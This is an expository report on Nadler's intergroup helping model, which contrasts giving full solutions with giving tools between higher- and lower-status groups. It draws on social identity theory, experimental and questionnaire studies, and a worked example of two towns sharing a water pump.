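# Full Solutions or Tools: Help Between Higher- and Lower-Status Groups

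## Why help between groups can express rank

Intergroup helping is help that passes from one group to another, or between two people who act as members of different groups. Examples include foreign aid and a programme through which a majority opens university places to a minority. Psychologists who study helping have mostly asked when individuals are generous. In *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, the social psychologist Arie Nadler (2002) asked how help affects the standing of both groups. He proposed that groups can keep their rank by giving help and contest it by refusing help, and that it matters whether the helper gives a full solution or a tool. This report calls his proposal the intergroup helping model.

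After the Oslo agreements of 1993, for example, organisers set up numerous joint projects between Israelis and Palestinians, on the theory that former enemies who work toward a common goal will come to trust each other. The Israelis brought more technical knowledge and more resources, and Nadler, Halabi and Harpaz-Gorodeisky (2007), in *Inter-Group Helping as Status Organizing Processes*, report that the Palestinians often resented having to depend on both. When Palestinians turned down help, they often baffled and offended the Israelis, who thought they were cooperating.

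This is weak evidence, because Nadler and colleagues give no counts and Palestinians in the 1990s had many reasons to be wary of Israelis that had nothing to do with know-how. But the case does raise the right question. Nobody in it claims that the help was useless, or even that the helpers meant badly, so why would people mind getting free help that they need?

### Gifts that nobody can return

Anthropologists linked giving to rank well before psychologists took up the question. Mauss's essay *The Gift*, first published in French in 1923–24, described the potlatch, a festival among peoples of the North American Pacific coast such as the Haida and the Kwakiutl. A chief gave goods lavishly to other chiefs, who later had to return larger gifts. The chiefs were competing with one another, and some even destroyed their own wealth to outdo a rival.

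A great gift can express rank because it puts the recipient publicly in debt. A chief who receives one stands below the giver until he returns it. If he returns more than he got, the original giver owes him. If he cannot return the gift, he remains the lower of the two. *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations*, Nadler and Halabi's 2006 report of their experiments, opens by quoting Mauss, who wrote that to accept without returning is to become "client and subservient". Nadler and Halabi also stress that the chief acts on behalf of his clan, which gains the rank he wins.

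Potlatch guests were rivals and mostly not in need, so the parallel with help is loose, but the differences make things worse for the recipient of help. A chief could at least plan his counter-gift. Someone who receives help has no agreed way to reciprocate and often lacks the means, which is why they needed help. Nadler (2020), in *Social Psychology of Helping Relations*, defines helping as voluntary behaviour that benefits a person in need, without expectation of a contingent or tangible return. This definition deliberately leaves room for intangible returns, so the helper may still gain prestige.

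Nadler and colleagues go further and describe steady one-way help as a kind of barter. The higher-status group supplies care and assistance, and in return the lower-status group treats the hierarchy, and its own place in it, as legitimate. Their example is relations between men and women in past centuries, when men met women's economic needs and women's acceptance of the arrangement helped to justify it. This is an interpretation, and no one has measured the exchange. "Barter" also probably makes the arrangement sound freer than it was for women who had few other ways to make a living.

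### Why members care how their group compares

Mauss's chiefs had obvious reasons to care about rank, but it is less obvious why an ordinary member of a group would feel lowered by help given to the whole group or to another member. The standard explanation is social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner, two psychologists at the University of Bristol, set out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979).

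Tajfel and Turner were trying to repair an older view, associated with Muzafer Sherif, that groups turn hostile when their interests conflict. If conflicting interests were the only cause, the groups at the bottom of a society should resent those at the top most. But decades of research had found that members of subordinate groups, including Black Americans and Maori, often disparaged their own group and admired the dominant one. Then, within about ten years, this pattern began to reverse, at a time when these groups were often less deprived than before. Tajfel and Turner thought a new search for a positive group identity could explain the reversal, which a change in resources could not.

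They built on a laboratory result. In the minimal group experiments, Tajfel and his co-workers divided participants into two groups at random but told them the split was based on something trivial, such as how they had guessed at a number of dots or whether they preferred Klee to Kandinsky. Each participant then worked alone through a booklet, splitting small sums of money between two other people identified only by a code number and a group. Participants could not award anything to themselves and never met the others, and the groups had no shared history or conflict.

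Participants still favoured their own group, and would even accept less for it in order to get more than the other group. For example, one split might give 12 to a member of their own group and 14 to a member of the other, while another gave 9 and 5. Someone who wanted the most for their own group would choose the first. Participants leaned toward choices like the second, though they also cared about fairness. The effect persisted when experimenters told them that they had been assigned to groups by chance.

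Participants may merely have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' reports after the session showed no shared idea of the proper way to behave, and that the few who guessed the hypothesis did not always follow it. Their motive for favouring their own group is harder to settle. *Intergroup Relations*, a handbook review by Ellemers and Scheepers (2025), lists several alternatives to the social identity explanation. People may favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return, or because they project their good opinion of themselves onto whatever group they are put in. Culture also makes some difference, as Japanese participants showed less of the bias than Americans. Ellemers and Scheepers conclude that several motives are at work and that which one dominates depends on the task. The experiments are therefore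 strong evidence that a group can begin to matter on almost no basis, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation.

In experiments from this debate, participants who were made to depend on the other group for their rewards showed less bias toward their own group, and in some cases came to favour the group they depended on. This bears on help because it means that dependence alone does not have to cause resentment. When help does cause resentment, something about the relation between the groups must be part of the reason.

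Social identity, in Tajfel and Turner's sense, is the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. They argue that people want to think well of themselves, and that group memberships raise or lower self-image because they carry good or bad associations. How good a group looks depends on how it compares with other groups on things that people value, so people want their own group to compare well and will try to do something about it when it doesn't.

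*Status* here means a group's standing relative to another on something both value. Tajfel and Turner stressed that it is the outcome of a comparison, not a commodity like wealth. A group can therefore lose status even while it gains a great deal materially. Help can easily have this effect because it provides material benefits while implying that the helping group has know-how the recipients lack. Nadler calls information that one's own group is inferior a threat to social identity, and suggests that receiving help from another group can be such information. This report uses *social identity threat* in that sense, whether the other group implies inferiority through words or behaviour.

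Members differ in their *ingroup identification*, which is how much belonging to the group matters to them. It covers seeing oneself as a typical member, feeling good about membership and being willing to put in effort for the group. It also changes with circumstances, and people who face discrimination may identify more strongly in response. Nadler and Halabi note that under threat, people who identify strongly unite, favour their group more and stereotype the other group more, while people who identify weakly tend to distance themselves further from their group.

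### Leaving, adapting or competing

Members of a group that compares badly with another can respond in several ways, most of which leave the hierarchy unchanged. They can leave for the higher group if the boundary is *permeable*, meaning that individuals can cross it through talent, effort or luck. The boundary is impermeable if they cannot, as in a caste system. Tajfel and Turner point out that leaving solves the problem only for the individual. The group's position stays the same, and losing members who might have led it makes a common effort harder.

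People who stay in a lower-status group can change how they compare it with others. In one experiment, children who had to build a hut from worse materials than a rival group compared other things instead, such as what they had built around the hut. People can also keep the same trait but treat it as good rather than bad, as in "Black is beautiful." Or they can compare their group with one of lower status instead of the one above it, which Tajfel and Turner offer as an explanation for racism among poor whites. These changes can restore self-respect while leaving housing, jobs and income as unequal as before.

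A lower-status group can also compete to change the actual ranking. Two beliefs about the ranking affect whether it will. *Perceived stability* is how likely people think the status gap is to last, and *perceived legitimacy* is how fair or deserved they think it is. Either belief can be wrong. Tajfel and Turner illustrate stability with two football teams that finish first and second in their league. Nobody disputes which did better, but a new season is coming, so the runner-up keeps comparing itself with the champion and trying to beat it. When no one can imagine a different order, the comparison fades and the lower-status group may accept its place. Tajfel and Turner call status relations secure in that case and insecure once people begin to question them. A higher-status group can also feel insecure, because it could lose its lead.

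The football example also shows that people can hold one belief without the other, since the runner-up thinks its rank is entirely fair and entirely changeable. People can also think their position is unjust but see no way to change it. Nadler tends to treat illegitimacy as implying instability, writing of inequality that people see as illegitimate "and, hence, unstable". This is often true in politics, where a hierarchy that has lost its justification looks easier to topple, but it is an empirical claim and could be wrong. Nadler and Halabi later concentrated on stability, citing research in which it had the stronger effect on how lower-status groups behave toward higher-status ones.

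Collective effort depends on members being unable to leave easily, still identifying with the group, still comparing themselves with the group above, and thinking the gap both unfair and open to change. In an early experiment by Turner, 144 male undergraduates discussed an issue in competing groups. Groups favoured themselves more against a similar rival than a dissimilar one when the experimenters had declared one side definitely superior, but not when they had left the matter open. Turner and Tajfel admitted that these data were rather complex. The meta-analysis that Ellemers and Scheepers cite gives clearer support. Higher-status groups generally show more bias in their own favour, but lower-status groups match them when boundaries are closed and the gap looks both illegitimate and unstable. These findings concern attitudes rather than actions such as campaigns or strikes. Ellemers and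 Scheepers also note that a group whose low status looks permanent sometimes attacks the group above directly, because ordinary improvement seems hopeless.

### When one person's help stands for a group's

Research on individuals had shown that being helped can threaten self-esteem because it suggests dependence on the helper and inferiority to them. It had also shown that people sometimes put up with hardship to avoid being helped. Nadler extended this work to groups, where help can threaten the standing that members share.

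The extension needs a rule for telling help between individuals from help between groups, since in practice it is nearly always one person who helps another. Tajfel and Turner imagined a scale. At one end, people deal with each other purely as individuals, as a husband and wife or two old friends nearly do. At the other end, only group membership counts, as with soldiers from opposing armies in a battle. Real encounters fall in between, and they move closer to the group end as the conflict between the groups sharpens. Nadler's condition is that help becomes intergroup help only when the group identities are salient, meaning that the people involved have them in mind at the time. A Palestinian engineer who asks an Israeli friend of twenty years to check a calculation is probably just asking a friend. If the engineer instead asks an Israeli stranger, in a project set up to bring Israelis and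 Palestinians together, both are likely to have their group identities in mind, and the help would count as intergroup help.

Salience depends on how people experience an encounter, so researchers have to ask them. Nadler and Halabi asked participants whether their experiment felt like an interaction between groups, between representatives of two groups, or between two individual students. In some societies, group identity becomes salient almost automatically. They cite work on Israel which found that Arabs and Jews experience even a one-to-one conversation as a meeting of groups. Nadler notes that altruism and empathy also move people to help across group lines, so salient identities do not make every act of help an attempt to assert rank.

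Sometimes the terms of the help make the recipient's group obvious. Nadler's longest example is affirmative action, in which recipients get a place or a post partly because of their group. In the experiments he reviews, women who learned that they had been given a leadership role because of their sex rated their own leadership lower than women chosen on merit, and in one study they chose a less demanding task afterwards. Men chosen because of their sex did not rate their leadership lower. Women also did not avoid the harder task when the experimenters gave them positive information about their qualifications. The preference seems to have done harm mainly when women had no explanation for their selection other than their sex.

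## What separates a full solution from a tool

In Nadler's account, the effect of help on a group's standing depends partly on what the helper gives. Nadler defines *dependency-oriented help* as giving the recipient "the full solution to the problem", and *autonomy-oriented help* as giving "the tools to solve their problems on their own". Writing the answer on a pupil's worksheet is dependency-oriented help, while explaining the method is autonomy-oriented.

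Nadler also thinks a full solution implies that recipients cannot help solve their own problem, while a tool implies that they are capable and only lack the means. He expects full solutions to maintain or widen the gap between the groups, and tools to narrow it. These claims may be true, but they should not be part of the definition. If researchers called help dependency-oriented because the gap stayed wide afterwards, it would be true by definition that dependency-oriented help keeps gaps wide.

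### The ideas Nadler built on

Nadler drew on research about children asking for help at school. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, writes that early studies of child development treated asking for help as a sign of dependence, so a child who kept asking after early childhood seemed immature or badly brought up. She treats asking as a skill, since learners who use adults and classmates well can learn more. Educational researchers now separate *instrumental* requests, for a hint that improves the pupil's own understanding, from *executive* requests, for the answer itself. TaleAfrica's *The Motivational Role of Adaptive Help Seeking in Self-Regulated Learning* (2021), a summary of such research, notes that pupils ask for the answer either because they lack the knowledge or because they want to finish quickly. A pupil who asks for the answer may therefore be able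 to work it out.

In that research, the pupil chooses between a hint and an answer. Nadler's distinction also covers what the helper chooses to give, which may not match what the other person wants. For example, a helper may give an answer to someone who wants to learn a method.

The idea that help reflects a view of the recipient comes more from Brickman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (1982), whom Nadler and Halabi cite. *Models of helping and coping* separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for solving it. Someone whose house burns down because of a neighbour's carelessness did not cause the problem, but may still have to organise the rebuilding. The paper's four models of helping differ in which of these responsibilities, if any, they assign to the recipient.

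| Model | Responsible for the problem? | Responsible for the solution? | What people supposedly need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Yes | Yes | Motivation |
| Compensatory | No | Yes | Power |
| Medical | No | No | Treatment |
| Enlightenment | Yes | No | Discipline |

Dependency-oriented help fits the medical model best, and autonomy-oriented help fits the compensatory model best. The other two models fit less well because they call for a pep talk or strict supervision, and neither is a solution or a tool. In *Helping and Coping Attributions*, Stepleman, Darcy and Tracey (2005) built a questionnaire that measures responsibility both for causing a problem and for solving it, and gave it to 202 college students. Nadler's distinction concerns only who can solve the problem.

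The distinction between full solutions and tools leaves out who caused the problem, so two people can receive the same full solution while the helper blames only one of them. Blame matters a good deal between groups because a lower-status group that thinks the status gap is unfair will usually also think that it did not cause its own problems, and it may object to the blame more than to the form of the help. Brickman and colleagues argue that help is less effective when helpers apply the wrong model to a situation.

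### Answers, hints, coupons and cash

In experiments, researchers usually give participants a task with right answers. In Nadler and Halabi's first experiment, the help was a note with the solutions to four difficult anagrams. The comparison group got no note, so the experiment could show how people react to full answers but not whether they would have preferred hints. Only the last of their four experiments compared answers with hints.

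Questionnaires about helping refugees or the poor need a different approach, because such help usually doesn't involve giving answers. In *A wolf in sheep's clothing*, Knab, Steffens and colleagues (2025) asked Germans and Israelis which kinds of help they would support. One dependency-oriented item was a petition demanding that refugees receive everything they need in kind, such as food coupons and clothes. The matching autonomy-oriented item was a petition for government money "so that they can provide for themselves". Ferolino, a psychologist at the University of San Carlos in the Philippines, similarly presented hypothetical anti-poverty programmes to participants as either dependency- or autonomy-oriented.

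The two methods test different kinds of help under the same names. A hint leaves recipients to find the answer themselves, and they may learn something by doing so. Cash lets refugees decide what to buy but doesn't teach them anything. Findings about one may therefore not apply to the other.

### What varies along with completeness

An unrequested note full of answers differs from a requested hint in several ways, and each can vary independently.

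The *completeness* of a solution depends on how someone describes the problem. The solution to one anagram fully solves that anagram but does little to help with the next. Knab and colleagues quote the proverb about giving a man a fish or teaching him to fish. The fish fully solves his hunger today but only a small part of his poverty. Helpers and recipients can disagree about what the problem is. An official who thinks it is hunger will see food coupons as a full solution, while a refugee who thinks it is having no say over daily life will see them as no solution at all.

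*Duration* causes more confusion, because writers use "temporary" in opposite ways. Nadler and Halabi call autonomy-oriented help "partial and temporary", meaning that the helper soon stops being involved. Hanioti, Roblain and colleagues (2024), in *A Helpful Measure to Measure Help*, call dependency-oriented help temporary because money runs out and clothes wear out, and the recipient then needs help again. Both uses make sense, but the first describes how long the helper stays involved and the second how long the benefit lasts. Neither has to match how complete the help is. For example, a pupil may get partial help for years, in the form of a small hint on every line of every exercise.

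Coupons and cash can have the same value and arrive on the same day each month, but only cash gives the recipient *control* over what to buy. That control may matter to people even if they would have bought much the same food.

The *implied view of competence* depends less on the kind of help than Nadler's definitions suggest. Nelson-Le Gall describes a 1972 experiment by Tessler and Schwartz in which students had to identify neurotic behaviour in recorded conversations. The experimenters told them that their performance depended on their mental health and intelligence, and let them consult guidelines. The guidelines were a tool, since the students still had to make the judgements. Yet students with high self-esteem consulted them later and less often than students with low self-esteem, so a tool can also be embarrassing to need. Tessler and Schwartz did not offer ready answers, so their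 experiment can't show whether needing those would have been more embarrassing.

Who gives the help matters too. Nelson-Le Gall reports that being tutored seems to be psychologically harder for pupils when the tutor is their own age or younger, even though tutoring is one of the most autonomy-oriented forms of help. She also notes that better achievement tends to raise pupils' opinion of their own ability. If so, help that embarrasses recipients at the time could still leave them thinking better of themselves once it has worked.

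Finally, help differs in whether the recipient requested it. *Assumptive help* is given without a request, on the assumption that the recipient needs it. In a study of Arab pupils in Israel that Nadler reviews, the test administrator gave pupils the answers to hard questions, which Nadler describes as both assumptive and dependency-oriented. The two often go together, but a stranger can interrupt with an unrequested hint, and a colleague facing a deadline can ask for a finished answer. If recipients dislike an unrequested answer, they may dislike the answer, the interruption or both, and researchers can find out which only by varying the two separately.

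### Cases that don't sort easily

For some kinds of help, it is more useful to ask about *capacity*, meaning what recipients can do or decide once the helper withdraws.

Researchers disagree about how to classify cash. Knab and colleagues count government money that refugees control as autonomy-oriented help. Hanioti and colleagues put donations of money in the same questionnaire item as food, clothes and toys, and count it as help that relieves immediate suffering. Either classification can be right, because whether cash builds capacity depends on its size and on what recipients can buy with it. A week's grocery money gives the recipient control for a week, while a grant large enough to buy a sewing machine or pay for a driving licence may leave them able to earn a living.

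Nadler counts affirmative action as autonomy-oriented, because it is meant to make members of disadvantaged groups independent by giving them the tools they need. This description fits a university place, which provides training, better than a senior post, which is itself what people were competing for and is therefore a full solution. In Brickman's terms, affirmative action looks compensatory, because its supporters hold that the group did not cause its disadvantage but can overcome it. Its critics say it marks beneficiaries as incompetent, and the leadership studies give them some support. Affirmative action can therefore provide a tool and still suggest inferiority, even though the two are supposed to belong to different kinds of help.

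A wheelchair ramp is a full and permanent solution to the problem of getting into a building, so it doesn't match Nadler and Halabi's description of autonomy-oriented help as partial and temporary. But it fits Nadler's original definition well, because people who use it get in by themselves whenever they like. The dependency-oriented alternative would be a porter who carries them up the steps. People learn nothing from using the ramp, so autonomy doesn't always require learning, and sometimes it only requires that no helper has to be present.

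Few patients feel that emergency surgery marks them as inferior, although it seems to be the purest form of dependency-oriented help. The surgeon does everything, and an unconscious patient can't contribute, choose or ask. One reason is that almost nobody can operate on themselves, so needing a surgeon doesn't make the patient look worse than other people. Surgery also usually restores the patient's capacity to live at home and work.

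Help can build an individual's capacity without building their group's, and the intergroup helping model is about the group's capacity. Suppose a poorer region has no surgeons and relies on visiting teams from a richer one. Every patient may recover fully while the region remains as dependent as before. Training local surgeons would be the autonomy-oriented alternative.

A tool can also create dependence when only the giver can repair it. If a consultant builds a spreadsheet that runs an office's payroll and does not explain how it works, the staff can run it every month without help until the tax rules change. Then they need the consultant, perhaps more than before, because nobody remembers how to do the payroll by hand. *Helping and Dependency*, a University of Connecticut course page, explains that people rely on the easiest source of something they need and stop looking for others, which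 then disappear for lack of interest. Its example is readers who buy most of their books from Amazon until the local bookshops close. The spreadsheet is autonomy-oriented help when it is handed over, but it may not be a few years later.

### Whether the two kinds are opposites

Knab and colleagues measured willingness to give full solutions and willingness to give tools in five studies, and the two were positively correlated every time. If they were opposites, we would expect people who favoured one to tend to oppose the other. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that willingness to give one kind of help does not predict willingness to give the other. Reliability is how consistently the questions within a scale go together, usually measured from 0 to 1, and many researchers want at least .70.

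| Study | Participants and recipients | Reliability, dependency scale | Reliability, autonomy scale | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Germans, refugees | .67 | .94 | .46 |
| 1b | Jewish Israelis, refugees | .83 | .94 | .75 |
| 2a | Residents near a German refugee shelter | .60 | .71 | .06, later .18 |
| 2b | Germans, Ukrainian refugees | .66 | .80 | .14 |
| 3 | Jewish Israelis, Arab Israelis | .83 | .88 | .80 |

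The dependency scale's reliability of .67 in Study 1a is a bit low, partly because it had only 4 items, while the autonomy scale had 13. By the standard formula, a 13-item dependency scale of the same quality would reach about .87. The remaining difference may come from the content of the items. Someone might sign a petition for food coupons because they want refugees to have enough to eat, or because they do not trust refugees with money. German politicians have proposed replacing cash with coupons, so the second motive is quite realistic. An item that both generous and suspicious people agree with will not measure either attitude well.

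Unreliable scales make correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises .46 to about .58 and the Israeli figures to about .85 and .94. The two scales in Israel therefore measured nearly the same thing, probably general willingness to help that group. The correlations in Studies 2a and 2b stay below .3 even after correction, so unreliability does not explain why the two kinds of help were only weakly correlated in Germany. Israelis reported feeling more threatened by the groups in question, so their main question may have been whether to help at all.

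Positive correlations also don't show that people have no preference, because a questionnaire lets someone agree to both petitions, whereas a donor with a fixed budget has to choose. Knab and colleagues suggest making participants choose in future studies. They also admit that they had trouble measuring and separating the two kinds of help, that no validated scale was available at the time, and that the items may have differed in the cost and effort they required.

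Hanioti and colleagues have since built a validated scale of help for refugees that divides help differently. They took 72 helping behaviours from interviews with 19 people who had helped refugees in Belgium, kept the 29 that came up at least three times, and had 108 students sort them. The final scale separates *Intergroup Giving*, which relieves suffering by meeting basic needs, from *Intergroup Acting*, which tries to correct injustice. Giving includes cooking meals, collecting donations and offering a room, while Acting includes demonstrating, voting and signing petitions.

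The scale works well for its own purpose. Students who intended to give later reported more giving but no more acting, and the reverse was true of students who intended to act. But Acting is political action on behalf of refugees, which is quite different from giving them a tool. Teaching refugees the local language is autonomy-oriented help in Nadler's sense, yet the scale has no obvious place for it. Questionnaires also classify petitions differently. Hanioti and colleagues count signing one as Acting, whereas Knab and colleagues count it as either kind of help, depending on what the petition demands. Results from the two scales are therefore hard to compare.

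The Giving and Acting factors are also correlated, at .50 in the student sample and .75 among 370 mostly French adults. Even so, a model with two separate factors fitted the adults' answers better than a model with one.

Hanioti and colleagues gave the same adults the Helping Orientation Inventory by Maki and colleagues, which is closer to Nadler's distinction but covers people's general attitude to helping individuals. It measures whether they like to solve others' problems for them (the dependency orientation), whether they want others to learn to solve their own (the autonomy orientation), and whether they think that help makes people needy. Giving correlated at .38 with the dependency orientation and .33 with the autonomy orientation, while Acting correlated with them at .29 and .38. Hanioti and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the differences are too small to treat Giving as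 another name for dependency-oriented help. The two orientations correlated with each other at .43, close to the figure in Study 1a. People who thought that help makes recipients needy tended to score lower on the dependency orientation (−.30), but their autonomy scores were about the same as everyone else's (−.01).

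## How the intergroup helping model works

Nadler combined the distinction between full solutions and tools with social identity theory to predict which groups will offer, ask for and accept each kind of help. He assumed that taking help from another group can threaten social identity, and that groups can assert, confirm or challenge a ranking when they give, seek or receive help. A lower-status group that accepts help may be tacitly admitting its dependence, while one that refuses may be trying to become independent and, eventually, equal.

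Many lower-status groups clearly welcome help from higher-status groups, although these premises alone imply that they would always dislike it. Nadler therefore made his predictions depend on the kind of help and on how people see the gap between the groups.

### From beliefs about the gap to choices about help

Nadler's argument about lower-status groups starts from Tajfel and Turner's claim that people try to raise their group's rank when they see the gap as illegitimate and unstable. Depending on the higher-status group conflicts with that aim, but people who accept the ranking will feel no such conflict. Since a full solution involves more dependence than a tool, people who see the gap as illegitimate and unstable should avoid full solutions. Those who see it as legitimate and stable should be fairly willing to ask for them, because the benefit outweighs a small loss of pride.

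The easiest part of the model to doubt is its claim that groups wanting equality will avoid full solutions. Such a group could accept every free solution and spend the savings on schools. Nadler assumes that its members will usually care more about what the help implies about their group than about what it saves them. That may be true when the help is an answer to a test question, which saves them very little, but it may be false when the help is a hospital.

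According to Nadler, higher-status groups want to keep their advantage, and full solutions let them help without passing on the skills that the other group would need to catch up. He therefore expects them to prefer giving full solutions, especially when they feel that their position is under threat. Nadler and colleagues later added that a threatened group will give a great deal of help, often unasked and even for easy problems. Helping with an easy problem can defend the group's rank because it implies that the recipients couldn't solve even that themselves.

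The table sets out the predictions, including these later additions.

| Group and role | Gap seen as stable and legitimate | Gap seen as unstable and illegitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-status group as giver | Prefers giving full solutions | Prefers full solutions more strongly, and gives more help, including unrequested help with easy problems |
| Higher-status group as seeker or receiver | Reluctant, unless need is high, the help is a tool or the matter is minor | More reluctant, with the same exceptions |
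| Lower-status group as seeker | Fairly willing to ask for full solutions | Avoids asking for full solutions, but may ask for tools |
| Lower-status group as receiver | Accepts full solutions fairly readily | Refuses or resents full solutions, but may accept tools or help that it can repay |
| Lower-status group as giver | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |

Two of these predictions differ between versions of the model. In 2002, Nadler expected a lower-status group that rejects the ranking to be reluctant to take any help from the higher-status group. It would turn to tools mainly when it needed help too badly to refuse. By 2006, Nadler and Halabi expected such a group to be reluctant only about full solutions. A group that refused tools as well as full solutions would therefore fit the earlier version better.

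It is also unclear what a higher-status group will do when it feels secure. In Nadler's 2002 version of the model, it still prefers to give full solutions, but people who are sure of their lead have little reason to withhold tools. Nadler and colleagues write that neither group wants to change a secure ranking, and that the higher-status group will help whenever the other needs it. The scenario study *On helping lower status out-groups* (Cunningham and Platow, 2007) found that when higher-status people's lead was unstable, they supported empowering help less for a lower-status group than for their own. When their lead was stable, the difference was not significant.

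### Two towns and a pump

Suppose two neighbouring towns both take pride in running their own services. The richer town has a team of engineers, and the poorer town has a water pump that breaks down every few months. The engineers can repair the pump each time, which is dependency-oriented help, or spend a few weeks training local people to maintain it, which is autonomy-oriented help. Their vans carry the richer town's name, so everyone has the two towns in mind.

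If people in both towns think the richer one earned its lead and will keep it, Nadler would expect the poorer town to phone whenever the pump fails and to be glad of the repair. Its residents don't hope to match the engineers, so relying on them hardly hurts their pride, and a repair gets the water running sooner than a training course would. The engineers would keep coming and probably wouldn't think of offering a course. This could go on for decades without ill feeling unless the engineers stopped coming. Nadler and colleagues expect a lower-status group to make angry demands when the help it is used to doesn't arrive.

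Now suppose the poorer town opens a technical college, and a newspaper reports that for years the regional government spent most of its water budget in the richer town. Residents of the poorer town come to see the gap between the towns as unfair and closing. Nadler would expect them to stop phoning for repairs and ask for training. The engineers would be keener than before to do repairs, perhaps fixing dripping taps nobody had mentioned, and less keen to run a course. They would probably feel hurt when residents sent them away, and the residents would feel patronised.

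If the pump fails in a heatwave, the poorer town may be unable to refuse the richer town's help. Nadler expects a group in urgent need to look for help that implies less dependence, or to accept help as part of a long-term relationship in which both sides give. Residents might ask for a local trainee to work alongside the engineers, or agree to lend the richer town their snowploughs every winter.

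Turning away a repair crew is also a quieter protest than marching on the richer town's council. Nadler and colleagues suggest that growing reluctance to accept help may be an early sign that a lower-status group wants change, because it is hard to openly confront people who look after you. If they are right, refusals should rise before open conflict does. Researchers could look for this in the records of aid programmes.

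Most of these choices have more ordinary explanations. Training takes longer, so a council that considered only costs might choose repairs whatever it thought about rank. Residents might want training because a local mechanic can get to the pump within the hour. Nadler's model adds the prediction that people's preferences will change when their beliefs about the status gap change, even if the costs and the need stay the same.

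### Who minds most

Nadler stresses that his predictions concern how individuals see the status gap, and that members of a group may see it differently. Even residents of one town who agree about the gap may not care equally, so in 2006 Nadler and Halabi added ingroup identification to the model.

Two residents of the poorer town might both think the gap is unfair and closing. One is a councillor whose family has lived there for generations, and the other moved there for the cheap rent and works in the richer town. Nadler and Halabi would expect the councillor to object more to the repair crew, but no such difference over training, because accepting it doesn't threaten the town's standing. Reluctance should therefore be greatest when someone identifies strongly with the group, sees the gap as unstable and is offered a full solution. Nadler and Halabi's experiments on recipients broadly fit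 this pattern. Nadler and colleagues extend the idea to givers, so the engineers who are proudest of the richer town should push repairs hardest when its lead is shrinking.

It is hard to change how stable a gap looks without changing anything else. News that the poorer town is catching up may also make its residents prouder of it, or make them think it already ranks higher than they had supposed. Nadler and Halabi acknowledge that either could have happened in the experiments where they told participants that a gap was narrowing, but say that an experiment that suggested instability in a different way had similar results.

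### When the higher-status group needs help

Nadler expects higher-status groups to be reluctant to ask a lower-status group for help, since depending on that group conflicts with ranking above it. They should be more willing when they need the help badly, when it is a tool rather than a full solution, or when it concerns something that matters little to their identity. Nadler contrasts help pulling a car out of the mud with financial advice. Similarly, the engineers might happily let a farmer from the poorer town tow their van but hate to see graduates of that town's new college repair the richer town's pump.

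Nadler describes an early experiment by Peleg in which 48 Jewish and 48 Arab women, all students in Israel, took a knowledge test and could ask the experimenter for help. The experimenter introduced herself to some as Jewish and to others as Arab. Nadler expected the Jewish students, as members of the higher-status group, to ask for less help from an Arab helper than from a Jewish one. But they asked for about the same amount from both, with averages of 3.1 for the Jewish helper and 2.7 for the Arab one. He suggested that the Jewish students may not have felt that their position was at risk, and called for studies that measure or vary that feeling.

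Nadler and colleagues later used the Jewish students' behaviour as evidence against the idea that the Arab students asked the Jewish helper for less because people dislike asking any other group for help. This is a fair point about the Arab students, but the prediction about the Jewish students had still failed.

Nadler says little about help that a lower-status group gives, although his premises suggest that giving could raise its standing. *Demonstrating knowledge*, by van Leeuwen and Täuber, reports two experiments on whether lower-status groups help others in order to show their own knowledge. In the first, with 103 participants, people who knew more gave more help when the other group requested it, but only if they belonged to the lower-status group. In higher-status groups, people who knew more offered more help. The college graduates might therefore be eager to repair the richer town's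 pump, especially if the richer town had to ask.

### Unfair but permanent, or fair but closing

Nadler's diagram of the model has two branches, one for a gap that people see as stable and legitimate and one for a gap that they see as unstable and illegitimate. This leaves out two of the four possible combinations of these beliefs. Nadler and colleagues defend joining the two beliefs by saying that they are highly correlated, and they quote Tajfel's remark that "a system perceived as illegitimate will contain the seeds of instability". This is a reason to expect the other combinations to be less common, but it doesn't show how people behave in them. They are still plausible, since people living under a colonial power with an overwhelming army could easily think its rule both unjust and permanent.

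Suppose the richer town got the region's only engineering college through a corrupt deal long ago, and nobody expects the college to move. Nadler's argument then supports two predictions. Residents of the poorer town can't catch up, so they gain little by refusing repairs. But Nadler's explanation for why people accept help willingly is that they have accepted their lower status, and these residents haven't. They might well call the engineers and resent them when they come. An experiment that recorded only whether people took the help would miss their resentment.

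People in the richer town, meanwhile, have no reason to fear losing their rank, but they may feel guilty about it. Nadler and colleagues cite research on *collective guilt*, which people feel when they think their group's advantage is illegitimate and can relieve by giving. Fear of losing rank, or *status anxiety*, can also lead a group to give more, but the two motives may produce different kinds of help. Unlike anxious givers, guilty ones have no reason to withhold training, so a gap that looks unfair but permanent could produce more training than the 2002 model would suggest.

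Now suppose everyone agrees that the richer town earned its lead by investing in apprenticeships, and the poorer town has begun to do the same. Its residents want to catch up, so they should prefer training to repairs. But because they have no grievance, they may not suspect the engineers' motives and might gladly accept an occasional repair.

Nadler and colleagues suggest that, in this case, people in the richer town who think their lead is fair will feel entitled to defend it directly, for instance by discriminating or using force. Those who feel guilty about their lead will avoid open force and defend it indirectly, by making the other town dependent on their help. Full solutions should therefore be most popular as a defence when a lead is both shrinking and unfair. If the lead is shrinking but fair, the richer town might close its apprenticeships to outsiders instead.

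This suggestion does not fit the experiments well, because most varied only stability. Telling pupils that another school is catching up gives them no reason to think their own school's better record is undeserved. Those pupils were probably in the fair but closing case, where Nadler and colleagues expect direct defence, but they could not show it because they could choose only between a full solution, a hint and no help. In another experiment, Arab pupils learned that the gap between Arab and Jewish test scores had stayed constant. They may still have thought the gap unfair, which would put them in the unfair but permanent case. If so, some of the support for the model comes from situations that Nadler's diagram does not cover.

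Chernyak-Hai, Halabi and Nadler (2014), in *Justified dependency*, came closer to separating beliefs about stability from beliefs about legitimacy. In two studies they varied how stable the hierarchy in Israel looked to Arab participants, and measured each participant's *system justification*, a general tendency to see existing social arrangements as fair. They then measured willingness to seek help from a Jewish helper. But system justification is not quite the same as believing that one particular gap is fair. To test all four combinations, researchers would have to vary stability and legitimacy separately and then offer both full solutions and tools.

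### What would count against the model

If the need and the cost were the same in every condition, these results would count against Nadler:

- Lower-status groups dislike full solutions just as much when they see the gap as stable and legitimate as when they see it as unstable and illegitimate.
- Lower-status groups that hope to catch up dislike hints and training as much as answers and repairs.
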